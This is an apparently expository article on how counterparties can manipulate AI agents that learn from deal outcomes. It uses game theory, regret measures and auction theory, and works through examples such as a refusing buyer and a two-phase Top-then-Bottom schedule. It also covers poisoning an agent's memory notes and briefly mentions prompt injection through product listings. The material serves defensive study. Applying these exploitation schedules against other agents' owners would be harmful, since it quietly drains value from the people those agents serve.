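# How Counterparties in Negotiation and Trade Can Shape AI Agents That Learn from Outcomes

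## How a counterparty can train an agent that learns from its deals

An AI agent can bargain, buy, sell or set prices for an owner, and its designers may let it learn from the results, so that offers that made money become more likely and offers that lost money become less likely. Those results depend partly on the counterparty, the other side of the deal. A buyer decides whether to accept a quote, and a supplier decides what quality to ship. The counterparty's interests differ from the owner's, and if it deals with the agent often enough, it can choose its responses based partly on what the agent will learn from them. Economists call this strategic teaching. AI researchers use the term opponent shaping when one agent models how its own actions will influence another agent's learning, and the online essay *Opponent shaping as a model for manipulation and cooperation* describes it as a way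 to do both.

The usual setting is a repeated game, in which the same players face the same strategic situation many times and see past results. The learner is an agent whose behaviour depends on the outcomes of its earlier deals. A shaper is a counterparty that chooses its actions partly for their effect on the learner's later behaviour. A successful shaper leaves the learner with a disposition, a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, such as conceding early or ordering from one supplier without looking at the others.

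### The feedback loop

In each deal, the agent acts, for instance by quoting a price, and the counterparty determines the outcome by accepting, refusing or countering. The owner's system turns that outcome into a score, usually a sum of money, and a learning rule uses the score to adjust how the agent acts next time.

The owner designs the agent, the score and the learning rule, but the counterparty supplies the outcomes the rule depends on. The score does not record the reason for an outcome. A refusal earns zero profit whether the buyer could not afford the price, had found a cheaper seller, or hoped for a lower quote tomorrow.

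Each of the shaper's actions therefore both earns something now and changes the learner. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) treats the learner's accumulated experience as a state that the shaper's actions change and that governs later responses and rewards. A profitable plan may lead the learner through states that repeating one fixed strategy would never produce.

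### A buyer that refuses

For example, a selling agent might repeatedly offer a good that costs it 4 to the same buyer, who values it at 12. The agent can quote 10 or 7 each round. A sale at 10 gives the seller a gain of 6 and the buyer a gain of 2, while a sale at 7 gives the seller 3 and the buyer 5. If the buyer refuses, neither gains anything. The buyer refuses every quote of 10 and accepts every quote of 7, although a buyer who considered only the current round would accept either. The agent tries both prices, records an average profit of 0 at 10 and 3 at 7, and settles on 7.

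Each time the buyer refuses to pay 10, it gives up a gain of 2, but each later purchase at 7 gains it 3 more than a purchase at 10 would. Five refusals cost the buyer 10, which it recovers within four purchases at 7. Over 100 rounds with five refusals, the buyer ends up with 475 instead of 200, and the seller with 285 instead of 600. If the agent occasionally tries 10 again, the buyer must refuse again to keep the price at 7, losing another 2 each time.

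A seller that always charged 10 would have earned 6 a round, because a buyer who values the good at 12 and cannot teach the seller to lower its price gains 2 by accepting and nothing by refusing. But the owner presumably chose a learning agent because it did not know what buyers would pay. A buyer who values the good at 8 also refuses 10 and accepts 7, but does so honestly. The seller that always charges 10 earns nothing from that buyer, while the learner earns 3. If all buyers answered honestly, and some valued the good at 12 and the rest at 8, a fixed price of 10 would earn more than a fixed price of 7 only if more than half of them valued it at 12.

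The agent's records look the same for both buyers. *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (Schipper, 2015) examines learning rules with this limitation, which take account of the learner's own payoffs and the other side's actions but not the other side's payoffs. In a small example, Rowena and Colin would each earn 13 in the game's only Nash equilibrium, the pair of actions from which neither player gains by changing only their own action. Rowena can instead act as she would if her payoffs were different and another action were always her best one. Colin, who learns by such a rule, must then respond as he would in that other game. Rowena earns 15 and Colin earns 7. Schipper concluded that players have no incentive to adopt any rule of this kind that leads to Nash equilibrium in every finite game, because a player who faces such a rule does better to teach.

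Regret, the usual measure of learning, barely reflects the seller's loss. It is how much more a learner would have earned by playing its single best fixed action throughout, given what the other side did. Given this buyer's actions, the best fixed price was 7, which would have earned 300 over the 100 rounds, so the agent's regret is 15, or 0.15 a round. A no-regret algorithm is a learning rule whose average regret per round shrinks to zero as play goes on, and by that standard the agent has learned well.

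Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, described the same trap on exchanges that sell advertising space on web pages. Many of these auctions have only one bidder, so the publisher's revenue depends on the minimum price it sets. A buyer who accepts only prices below some tiny amount will eventually bring any no-regret algorithm down to that amount, and the smaller the algorithm's regret, the faster this happens. The researchers judged the no-regret guarantee "fairly useless" here and proposed measuring strategic regret instead, which is how much less the seller earns than the best fixed price would have earned from a truthful buyer. In the example above, strategic regret measured in profit is 315, more than half of what the seller could have made.

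A counterparty can manipulate some learning rules much faster. Suppose a seller knows only that the buyer's value lies between 0 and 1, and halves the range after every answer. It first offers 0.5, and if a buyer who values the good at 1 refuses, the seller searches only below 0.5 from then on. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, pointed out that a single false refusal can push the price below half the buyer's value.

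Impatience discourages the buyer from holding out for a lower price. Suppose the buyer values a gain one round later at a fraction γ of the same gain now, and the dealings have no fixed end. Paying 10 for ever is worth 2/(1 − γ), while refusing five times and then paying 7 for ever is worth 5γ⁵/(1 − γ). Refusing is better only if γ⁵ exceeds 0.4, which means a γ above about 0.83. If the seller lowered the price only after twenty refusals, the threshold would rise to about 0.955. Mohri and Muñoz Medina's algorithm uses this impatience by having the seller repeat a refused price for several rounds, so that a buyer that refuses a price below its value misses several purchases. The delay does not deter a perfectly patient buyer. Amin and colleagues proved that without discounting, any seller's algorithm suffers a strategic regret that grows in proportion to the length of play.

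### Outcomes, arguments and hidden instructions

The refusing buyer only needs to say yes or no, which makes training through outcomes different from persuasion and prompt injection. In persuasion, a buyer might claim that a competitor sells at 7, and a language model that accepts the claim lowers its quote in the same conversation. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document or product listing, and the model follows them when it reads the text for information. Both can benefit the counterparty in a single deal, even if the agent never learns from its deals.

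Refusing 10 helps the buyer only if the seller learns from it. If the seller's pricing rule is fixed, the buyer loses 2 each time and the price doesn't change. An owner can therefore tell the methods apart by freezing the agent, so that it writes no new notes and gets no updates, and checking whether the tactic still works. The distinction also matters for defence, because an owner can screen messages for false claims and planted commands, but any buyer is entitled to decline a price. The methods can be combined. If the agent writes the false claim about the competitor into its notes, the claim keeps lowering quotes in later deals.

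### Where the lesson stays

A simple pricing program stores what it learns in a table of past profits. A system built on a language model can store lessons in several places, which differ in how long a lesson lasts and whom it affects.

A counterparty can most immediately influence an agent within the current conversation. After a buyer has refused five times, the model processes those refusals before it produces the next quote, and they alone may lead it to come down to 7. The effect ends with the conversation unless another part of the system carries it over. Agent memory can do this by storing notes or records that the model reads later, which change its behaviour without changing its weights, the numerical parameters that training sets. How far the effect spreads depends on what a note says and which sessions read it. A note that one customer never pays more than 7 affects only that customer,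 but if every session reads a note that quotes of 10 fail, buyers who never refused anything also get the discount. The owner can at least read and delete such notes.

A lesson stored in the model's weights is harder to find. In continual learning, the owner or developer updates the weights from experience after deployment, and a run of refusals may make the model less likely to quote 10 whenever a similar situation arises. An auditor has no written record of this lesson to delete. The owner can restore an earlier copy of the model, but loses whatever else the model has learned since.

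The slowest route is through the training data for the next model version. If a developer keeps transcripts and results of deals for later training, one buyer's refusals are mixed with the records of many other customers. They may have little effect, or the developer may filter them out, and the buyer gains nothing until the new version is released. But any disposition the model did learn from them would affect everyone who uses that version. Products differ in which of these routes are open.

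### Concession, trust and favour

The refusing buyer wants the agent to give up more of the gain from each deal. Other shapers want the agent to trust them. A supplier might ship faultless goods for months to a buying agent whose score counts the cost of inspections as well as the cost of defects. The agent learns that inspections find no defects and stops inspecting, and the supplier then begins to mix in inferior stock. Building this trust may cost the supplier little, since honest deliveries can be profitable. Human firms face the same temptation. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Reputation Effects* include, among the field's questions, when firms maintain good reputations and when they run them down.

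A counterparty can train an agent to favour it over rivals. Suppose an agent divides its orders among suppliers according to the margin it has earned from each. One supplier gives generous rebates on the first orders, then stops them once the agent is sending it most of its business. If the agent seldom tries the other suppliers, it will be slow to learn whether they now offer better margins. Those suppliers also lose orders, even though their own dealings with the agent went well.

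### An older idea in economics

Economists studied this possibility well before AI agents made deals. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) analysed one long-lived player who meets a sequence of opponents, each of whom plays once but has seen all earlier play. If the opponents initially believe there is some chance that the long-lived player always takes the action it would most like to commit to, a sufficiently patient player can count on nearly the payoff from that commitment. In their 1998 book *The Theory of Learning in Games*, they wrote that a player may try to "manipulate his opponent's learning process", and observed that models of reputation had not treated this as a matter of learning. Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008) followed up on that remark in *Rage Against the Machines*, an experiment with people and learning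 programs, and called such manipulation strategic teaching, a term they borrowed from the economists Camerer and Ho.

Most models of learning nevertheless left teaching out. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Learning and Equilibrium*, gave the standard justification that when people meet at random in a large anonymous population, nobody expects to face the same opponent again soon, so it is not worth giving up a payoff today to influence that opponent's future play. This reasoning does not apply to an advertiser who bids for thousands of page views a day from one publisher, and it probably does not apply to a buyer who meets many copies of a single selling agent that share their notes. The abstract of the National Science Foundation grant that supported Schipper's work, which Grantome reproduces, already mentioned computerized agents with adaptive rules and the expectation that people might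 invest resources in manipulating learning players.

Much of this work uses a player's Stackelberg value as its benchmark. This is the most the player can earn per round by announcing and committing to a fixed strategy, to which the other side then responds as well as it can. The refusing buyer's Stackelberg value is 5, because if the buyer could commit to accepting 7 and nothing higher, the seller's best reply would be to quote 7. Without that commitment, the buyer would get 2 in a single deal, because the seller could quote 10 and rely on the buyer to accept.

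Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that under mild assumptions a shaper can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner. The shaper plays its Stackelberg strategy, adjusted slightly so that the reply it wants is strictly the learner's best. Any other reply then adds to the learner's regret, so a no-regret algorithm gives other replies in only a vanishing share of rounds. The shaper must know what the learner earns from each outcome and be able to rely on it to learn well, but doesn't need access to its code or memory.

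A shaper can gain more than this against some learners. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, note that against many standard no-regret algorithms a shaper can profit by playing one way for the first half of the rounds and another way for the second. This often hurts the learner, although in some contract settings both sides end up better off. Deng and colleagues proved that a shaper can beat its Stackelberg value against a no-regret learner only if the learner has at least three actions, so a shaper can't do this to a no-regret seller with only two prices.

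## A repeated game in which steering a learner pays

The refusing buyer could bring a seller with two prices down to 7 but no lower. Deng and colleagues asked more generally how much a shaper can earn from a learner, and which learners let it earn more than the Stackelberg value. In their model, two players meet for T rounds. In each round, both choose at the same time from a finite list of actions. Payoffs are added up across rounds, and every round counts equally. The shaper knows both players' payoffs. The learner uses a rule to choose its next action based on its past payoffs.

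### Regret, swap regret and mean-based learning

Let r(i, t) be what the learner would have earned from action i in round t, given what the shaper did in that round, and let iₜ be the action the learner actually took. Then

Regret = maxᵢ Σₜ [r(i, t) − r(iₜ, t)]

where the sum runs over all T rounds. A no-regret algorithm keeps this quantity, in expectation, growing more slowly than T.

Swap regret is a finer comparison. Let π be a list of substitutes, with π(i) standing in for action i in exactly those rounds where the learner played i. Then

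Swap regret = max over π of Σₜ [r(π(iₜ), t) − r(iₜ, t)]

Ordinary regret is the special case in which every action gets the same substitute, so swap regret is never smaller than ordinary regret. Suppose a seller with several possible prices quoted 10 on weekdays and 7 at weekends. Its ordinary regret is low if no single price would have earned more over the whole week. Its swap regret is low only if 10 was about the best price for the weekdays alone and 7 was about the best for the weekends.

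Whereas both kinds of regret measure results, the mean-based property describes behaviour. Let S(i, t) be the total that action i would have earned over the first t rounds. A learning rule is mean-based if there is a small number δ, shrinking towards zero as T grows, such that

whenever S(i, t) < S(j, t) − δT, the rule plays i with probability at most δ.

A mean-based learner almost never plays an action whose total payoff has fallen clearly behind another's. Braverman and co-authors introduced this class of learners to study bidders in auctions, and it includes several of the most widely used no-regret algorithms. One of them, multiplicative weights, also called Hedge, plays each action with a probability proportional to exp(η × its total payoff), where the learning rate η sets how strongly the totals count. A mean-based learner gives a payoff from the first week the same weight as one from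 yesterday.

### What a shaper can secure, and when it can get no more

The shaper can secure nearly the Stackelberg value, V, per round against any no-regret learner by playing a slightly adjusted Stackelberg strategy. It can fix this strategy in advance, without observing what the learner does.

The guarantee depends on one assumption, that the learner has no weakly dominated action, meaning one that some mixture of its other actions always matches or beats. Suppose a learner earned the same from two actions whatever the shaper did, but the shaper profited from only one of them. The Stackelberg value assumes the learner would choose that one, but the learner's payoffs would give it no reason to prefer it.

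The guarantee also depends on there being only one learner. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives a small counterexample with a third player and two learners, who each earn 1 when they coordinate and nothing otherwise. The learners can coordinate on either of two equilibria, one that gives the third player 1 and one that gives it 0. The third player's Stackelberg value is 1 if the learners settle on the equilibrium it prefers, but two no-regret learners that start on the other one will stay there without regret. In a variant, the third player gets 0 in every equilibrium between the learners, yet two no-regret learners can fall into a three-round cycle in which it loses an average of a third of a unit per round. So a supplier facing several learning buyers whose payoffs depend on one another cannot rely on the two-player result.

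Deng and colleagues proved that if any one of three conditions holds, V is also a ceiling, apart from an amount that becomes negligible per round. These ceilings apply even to a shaper that watches the learner and adapts.

One condition is that the game is constant-sum, meaning the two players' payoffs always add up to the same number. The proof averages the shaper's actions over the whole game into one mixed strategy, a set of probabilities for its actions. A no-regret learner earns about as much as its best fixed reply to that mixture would have earned. The shaper gets the rest of the constant sum, so it earns no more than it would by playing the mixture openly against an opponent who replied as well as possible. The order of the shaper's actions can't help it, because the bound depends only on their average. In such games the Stackelberg value also equals the ordinary equilibrium payoff,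 so even the guaranteed V is no more than the shaper would get in equilibrium.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis later showed in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that in a zero-sum game, where the constant is zero, the shaper's excess over the value of the game is at most the learner's regret. A shaper that picks its best reply in each round, without planning ahead, also comes within the learner's regret of the best possible plan. In *The Optimal Strategy Against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games*, Guo and Mu (2023) found the exact best plan against Hedge for zero-sum games where each player has two actions and neither player has an action that is always best. This plan repeats a short cycle of actions for all but a small stretch at the end of the game.

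The ceiling also holds in every game if the learner has no swap regret. We can group the rounds by the learner's action and average the shaper's actions within each group. If the learner's action in some large group were not a best reply to that average, the learner would have earned more by switching to a better action throughout the group, so its swap regret would be large. In nearly all rounds, therefore, the learner's action is a best reply to the shaper's average in that group. V is by definition the most a shaper can earn from any mixture when the learner plays a best reply to it, so the shaper cannot average more than V in any such group.

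Learners with only two actions get the same protection without any special algorithm. They have only three ways to substitute actions: always play the first, always play the second, or exchange the two. The gain from the exchange is the sum of the gains from the other two changes. For instance, the seller that met the refusing buyer would have earned 15 more by always quoting 7 and 285 less by always quoting 10, so exchanging the prices would have lowered its profit by 270. If neither constant action would gain the learner much, the exchange wouldn't either, so a no-regret learner with two actions has no swap regret.

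This ceiling is easy to underestimate, because a shaper can seem to profit from timing when it could do as well without it. Suppose a buying agent decides only whether to inspect a delivery. Inspection costs it 1 and saves it 5 if the goods are bad, and defects always come to light later, so the agent can tell what it would have earned either way. Each good delivery moves "don't inspect" up by 1 relative to "inspect" in the agent's record, and each bad one moves it down by 4. A supplier that ships good stock for 400 rounds can then ship bad stock for 100 before the agent starts to inspect. But a supplier that openly committed to making one delivery in five bad, at random, would also give the agent no reason to inspect, since the expected saving of 1 equals the cost. Over 500 rounds, it too would get 100 bad deliveries past the agent on average.

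### Top for 500 rounds, then Bottom

When the learner has three actions, the shaper can get a higher payoff by timing its own actions. Deng and colleagues proved this with a game they constructed for the proof, in which the actions don't represent prices or products. The shaper chooses Top or Bottom, the learner chooses Left, Mid or Right, and each cell gives the shaper's payoff and then the learner's. The 0.1 replaces a quantity that shrinks in the original proof as the game gets longer.

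| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The shaper gets a positive payoff only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. It cannot make its average payoff positive by committing to a strategy in advance. If it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, which gives the shaper −2. If it commits to playing Bottom half the time or less, Right can be a best reply, but the shaper then loses 2 under Top at least as often as it gains 2 under Bottom. Left always gives the shaper 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

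Now suppose the game runs for 1,000 rounds against a learner that always plays the action that would have earned it the highest total so far. The shaper plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. The table shows these totals for each of the learner's actions and the shaper's actual earnings. It assumes the learner starts with Left, when all totals are tied at zero.

| After round | Left | Mid | Right | Learner's choice in the rounds just played | Shaper's earnings so far |
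|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 775 | −225 | −225 | 0 | Right | 450 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | Right | 900 |

During the Top phase, Left is the learner's best action and builds up a small lead of 50, while Mid falls to −500. When the shaper switches to Bottom, Left loses 1 a round, so its lead is gone after 50 rounds. Right then has the best total, and Mid needs all 500 rounds of the second phase to recover from −500. The learner therefore plays Right for the remaining 450 rounds and earns nothing, although it would earn 1 a round from Mid. The shaper earns 2 a round during that time, about 900 in all, which averages 0.9 a round over both phases, compared with a Stackelberg value of 0.

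The learner earned 50 in the first phase, lost 50 at the start of the second, and made 0 a round after that, so it ended with nothing. If the shaper had played Top throughout, the learner would have earned 100 and the shaper 0.

The learner earned 0 over the 1,000 rounds. Always playing Mid or Right would also have earned 0, and always playing Left would have earned −450, so the learner's regret is exactly zero. An owner who judged the agent by ordinary regret would see no problem, because it did as well as any fixed action could have. Swap regret is calculated separately for each action the learner played. In the 450 rounds in which the learner played Right, the shaper always played Bottom, and Mid would have earned 1 each time. No other action would have done better in the rounds in which the learner played Left, so the swap regret is 450, or 0.45 a round.

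To measure swap regret, the owner must know what the other actions would have earned. The theorems cover both learners that see this after every round and learners that see only the payoff of the action they took. A seller is usually the second kind, since a buyer who accepts 7 does not reveal whether it would have paid 10. The owner could then only estimate the figure of 450, by having the agent occasionally try other actions.

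Real algorithms switch more gradually. With Hedge and a learning rate of 0.05, near the textbook choice for a game of this length, the same schedule earns the shaper an expected total of roughly 590. Most of the shortfall comes from the first phase, because Left's lead over Right grows by only 0.1 a round. Hedge therefore keeps playing Right for some time, and the shaper loses 2 each time it does. The learner's regret would be about 9 and its swap regret about 330. In longer games, the usual learning rate makes the uncertain stretches a smaller share of the game, so the shaper's average payoff moves back towards 0.9 a round.

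If Left's payoff under Top is a instead of 0.1, Left leads by 500a after 500 rounds, and the shaper must then play Bottom for 500a rounds before the learner switches to Right. The shaper's total against the idealised learner is 1,000(1 − a). A smaller a shortens the wait but gives the learner less reason to settle on Left. Deng and colleagues set a to the square root of δ, the threshold in the definition of mean-based learning, so a shrinks as the game gets longer. Both the wait and the time the learner needs to settle then take up a negligible share of the rounds, and the shaper's average payoff approaches 1 a round. The schedule works against every mean-based algorithm, so the shaper doesn't have to know which one the learner uses.

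### The learner's totals as a state

A mean-based learner's next action depends almost entirely on its running totals, so Deng and colleagues treated those totals as the learner's state. The state is a point in a space with one dimension for each of the learner's actions, and each action the shaper takes moves the point in a known direction. The space is divided into regions, one for each action that can have the largest total, and the learner plays the action for the region the point is in. To plan against the learner, the shaper chooses a path for the point, and its earnings depend on what it does in each region along that path.

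Only differences between totals affect the learner. Right's total is always zero in the example, so the learner's state can be described by a point whose coordinates are the totals of Left and Mid. Each round of Top moves the point by (0.1, −1), and each round of Bottom moves it by (−1, 1). The shaper's path runs from (0, 0) to (50, −500), then to (0, −450), and ends at (−450, 0). The shaper earns money when both totals are negative, because the learner then plays Right. But each profitable round of Bottom also moves the point 1 closer to Mid's region, where the shaper would lose 2 a round. Playing Top first helps because it puts the point 500 rounds of Bottom away from that region, and the shaper loses nothing in this phase as long as the learner plays Left.

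At the end of the path, the shaper has used up this distance, and another round of Bottom would make Mid the leader. To repeat the trick, the shaper would have to bring Left back into the lead. Left is now 450 behind and regains only 0.1 for each round of Top, so this would take 4,500 rounds, during which the learner would play Right and the shaper would lose 9,000. The shaper can still keep what it has earned by alternating Top and Bottom, which averages 0 a round, or by ending the relationship.

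The shaper's plan therefore depends on how long it expects the dealings to last. Doubling both phases doubles the profit, so a shaper that expects 2,000 rounds should play Top for the first 1,000. If the learner's owner then ends the arrangement after those 1,000 rounds, the shaper earns nothing.

Deng and colleagues also showed that a shaper can replace several consecutive moves within one region by their average without changing its earnings, so its earnings depend only on where the path crosses from one region to another. They conjectured that some best plan is always either a path from the starting point with at most as many steps as the learner has actions, or a loop of that many steps which the shaper repeats, possibly on a growing scale. They left open how to find the best path.

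### Is haggling constant-sum?

When a sale is certain to happen, haggling over the price is a constant-sum game, in which one side gains what the other loses. In the refusing buyer's case, the two sides' gains add up to 8 whether the price is 10 or 7. If this were true of all haggling, the constant-sum result would protect any no-regret agent that haggles.

But talks can fail, and then both sides get nothing. Deng and colleagues' definition requires the same sum for every pair of actions, so a game where the sum is 8 after a sale and 0 after a refusal does not meet it. The buyer taught the seller by refusing. If an outside party imposed a sale in every round and the two sides argued only about the division, the buyer could make a high quote unprofitable only by taking the money itself. The sum also varies if delay leaves both sides worse off, or if the parties care about different things.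 A buyer who wants early delivery and a seller who mostly wants a high price can both gain by trading one for the other, so the sum depends on the terms they reach.

The protection for constant-sum games therefore does not extend to ordinary bargaining, where a patient counterparty can get at least its Stackelberg value. In haggling over price alone, that value is already the most it can get. The refusing buyer's Stackelberg value of 5 is its highest payoff in the game, so no two-phase plan could improve on it. If the seller could also quote 5, a buyer known to reject anything higher would get 7, again the highest payoff available. A plan like Top-then-Bottom can do better only where commitment gives the shaper less than its best outcome, as may happen when the parties also negotiate quality, effort or delivery and the learner chooses among at least three responses.

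Bargaining also usually involves private information, such as the worst price a party would accept (its reservation price). *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) extends the analysis to such games. Without private information, low swap regret is both sufficient and necessary to hold a shaper to its Stackelberg value. With private information, the paper proves that a stronger requirement, low polytope swap regret, is sufficient and that low linear swap regret is necessary. It conjectures that low polytope swap regret is also necessary. It also shows that even approximating the Stackelberg value in these games is computationally hard in general.

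### How hard it is to find the best plan

In the example, two phases were enough, and one could find the best round to switch by trying all 1,000. With many actions, the number of possible paths grows very quickly. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, proved that unless P = NP, any efficient method of planning against Hedge falls short of the best plan in some games by at least a fixed amount per round. P = NP would mean that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, which most computer scientists doubt.

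The proof turns a version of the travelling salesman problem into a game. In this version, every road between two of n cities has a value of 1 or 2, and the task is to find the most valuable round trip that visits each city once. The shaper can play any road, and the learner can play any road or one of two alarms for each city. When the learner plays a road, the shaper earns that road's value if it plays the same road or one that leaves from the city at its end. By playing one road many times, the shaper gives that road the best record with the learner, and can then earn its value while moving on to the next road. If the shaper uses a city's incoming or outgoing roads too often, one of that city's alarms gets the best record, and the shaper earns almost nothing from then on. The plans that earn well are therefore round trips, and planning almost perfectly would mean solving the routing problem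 almost perfectly. When the learner starts with a prepared history, an efficient method cannot guarantee more than about 1069/1070 of the best total.

Assos and colleagues asked whether other learners are as hard to plan against. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis answered that the same barrier exists for every mean-based learner with a small enough threshold, including several relatives of Hedge. The barrier remains even if the shaper may randomise in every round, although being allowed to randomise makes the one-off commitment problem easy to solve.

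The construction resembles Top-then-Bottom played many times. It starts from a network of points, some joined by lines, and the task is to choose as many points as possible with no two joined. The shaper first plays a setup action that lowers the totals of all the learner's other actions below that of a neutral one. Each point has a learner action that rewards the shaper. Suppose the setup takes that action's total to −100. To exploit a point, the shaper "activates" it for 150 rounds, which earns nothing but raises the total to 50. It then "harvests" for about 50 rounds, earning close to 1 a round while the total falls back to zero. Every line has an alarm action, whose total the setup takes to −150 and which gains 1 whenever the shaper activates a point at either end. Activating one end brings the alarm to 0, which does no harm. Activating both brings it to 150, and the learner then plays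 the alarm instead of the action that rewards the shaper. The shaper therefore does best by finding the largest set of points with no two joined, a problem that is hard even to approximate.

These results concern the worst case, and a shaper can profit without finding the best plan in every game. In the game built from the routing problem, each road is worth 1 or 2, so a shaper that followed any round trip should collect about half of the best total or more. It cannot efficiently gain the last fraction of a per cent. The researchers also designed the games for their proofs, and the number of actions grows with the length of play. With only three responses and a few thousand rounds, by contrast, a shaper can simulate many schedules with two or three phases and pick the best. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis point out that their construction needs exactly tuned payoffs, and leave open how much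 the payoffs could vary at random before the barrier disappeared.

A shaper that knows the payoffs can always compute its Stackelberg strategy. For each of the learner's actions, the shaper considers the mixtures of its own actions to which that action is a best reply, and finds the one that gives it the highest payoff. It then chooses the best of these mixtures. Each search is a linear programme, which computers solve routinely even with thousands of actions. The shaper can do no better than this strategy against a learner with no swap regret.

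A more practical obstacle is that the shaper may not know the learner's payoffs. As Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis relate, Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli found games in which such a shaper needs exponentially many rounds to discover its Stackelberg strategy against some mean-based learners, but only a moderate number against learners with no swap regret. A shaper infers the learner's payoffs by changing its own behaviour and watching the response. A mean-based learner responds to its whole history, so the longer that history is, the more rounds it takes to shift. The long memory that kept the learner on Right for 450 rounds therefore also makes its payoffs slow to infer.

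A counterparty in a real market often knows roughly what the learner wants, because the rules of the transaction reveal it. A bidder wants to pay less than the item is worth, and a contractor wants to be paid more than the work costs. Assos and colleagues note that researchers have found efficient, nearly optimal plans for auctions, contracts and some other structured settings.

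## Auctions and contracts with a party that learns

In auctions and contracts, the shaper may be a seller facing a bidder that learns, a buyer facing a seller that learns, or an employer paying a worker that learns. Some evidence suggests that advertising markets contain both learners and shapers. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) cites a finding by Nekipelov and co-authors that most bidders on Bing behaved much as no-regret learners would. Amin and colleagues cite Edelman and Ostrovsky, who found that bidders in search auctions act strategically, at the seller's expense.

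### Free at first, expensive later

Braverman and colleagues analysed a model in which a seller offers a single bidder one item each round, such as advertising space beside a search result. The item's value to the bidder changes at random from round to round. The bidder knows the value before it bids, and for each value it keeps a separate record of how well every bid has done. In each round the seller decides which bids win and what they cost, but can't charge more than the bid. The bidder can always bid zero, in which case it pays nothing and doesn't get the item.

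In their example, scaled here to whole numbers and 1,200 rounds, an item is worth 1 to the buyer in half the rounds, 2 in a quarter and 4 in the remaining quarter. A seller who sets a fixed price can earn at most 1,200. A price of 1 sells in every round, a price of 2 in half of them and a price of 4 in a quarter, so all three earn that amount.

Suppose the seller instead accepts only bids of 0 and 4. A bid of 4 wins the item for free in the first 600 rounds and at a price of 4 in the last 600. A mean-based bidder, which plays whichever bid has the best total payoff so far, learns in the free rounds to bid 4 whatever the item is worth. When the item is worth 1, each free win adds 1 to that bid's total and each later purchase subtracts 3, so the bidder stops bidding 4 only after round 800. When the item is worth 2, each free win adds 2 and each later purchase subtracts 2, so the bidder keeps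 bidding 4 to the end.

| Item's value | Rounds | Gain from free items | Items bought at 4 | Paid to the seller | Bidder's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 300 | 100 | 400 | 0 |
| 2 | 300 | 300 | 150 | 600 | 0 |
| 4 | 300 | 600 | 150 | 600 | 600 |
| Total | 1,200 | 1,200 | 400 | 1,600 | 600 |

The seller earns a third more than it would at any fixed price. Whether the bidder is worse off depends on which fixed price is used for comparison. At a price of 1 the bidder would have kept 1,200, at a price of 2 it would have kept 600, and at a price of 4 it would have kept nothing. Part of the seller's extra revenue comes from selling more often, since the bidder gets the item in 1,000 of the 1,200 rounds.

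The items are worth 2,400 in total. The seller has missed 800 of this, because the bidder keeps 600 when the value is 4 and another 200 is lost in the late rounds in which the bidder stays out. Braverman and colleagues proved that a seller can collect almost all of the items' value by adding more possible bids, each with its own free and expensive periods. The seller times these periods so that the bidder buys in every round and, at every value, loses in the expensive periods about what it gained in the free ones. The seller can fix the schedule in advance, and the same schedule works for any distribution of the bidder's values.

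Even a sensible bidder might keep paying 4 for something worth 2, because it can't see the schedule. As Braverman and colleagues point out, it can't tell whether a run of high prices is the new normal or an exception.

Later papers removed some of the model's restrictions. *Prior-Free Dynamic Auctions with Low Regret Buyers* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) drops the assumption that values come from one fixed distribution and lets an adversary choose them. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) presents an auction that collects the full value from several mean-based bidders at once.

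These auctions are very different from the ones that search engines run. In a standard first-price or second-price auction, a bidder never gains by bidding more than the item is worth to it, so it can rule out such bids and avoid the free-item trap, but it may still overpay. Suppose that in the same example a bid of 2 always wins and costs 2, while a bid of 1 wins, and costs 1, only after round 400. When the item is worth 4, the bid of 2 gains 2 a round from the start, and the bid of 1 gains 3 a round from round 401. The bid of 1 does not catch up in total gains until round 1,200, so the bidder pays 2 throughout, although a bid of 1 would have won in two thirds of the rounds. The seller earns 1,400 in all.

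Braverman and colleagues showed that a seller facing a mean-based bidder that never overbids does best by lowering the minimum price over time. This result is more worrying for a real bidder than full extraction, because a falling minimum price looks like ordinary commerce. For some distributions of values, the strategy earns the seller any chosen multiple of the best fixed-price revenue, though its revenue can also fall far short of the items' full value.

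### Bidding rules that resist

The bidder in the free-item auction had already learned to stop after round 800 when the item was worth 1, but it didn't apply this lesson when the item was worth 2. If it had, it would have avoided 100 purchases that lost 2 each and ended with a net gain of 200 at that value instead of nothing.

Braverman and colleagues built a bidding rule that, for each value, keeps regret low against every fixed bid and also against the way the bidder behaved at each lower value. Low regret of the second kind means the bidder would have gained little by acting as if the item were worth less. A truthful auction must satisfy the same condition, and the best truthful auction for a single buyer is a fixed price, so the seller can't do noticeably better than that. If several bidders all use the rule, the seller does best to run the optimal one-off auction every round.

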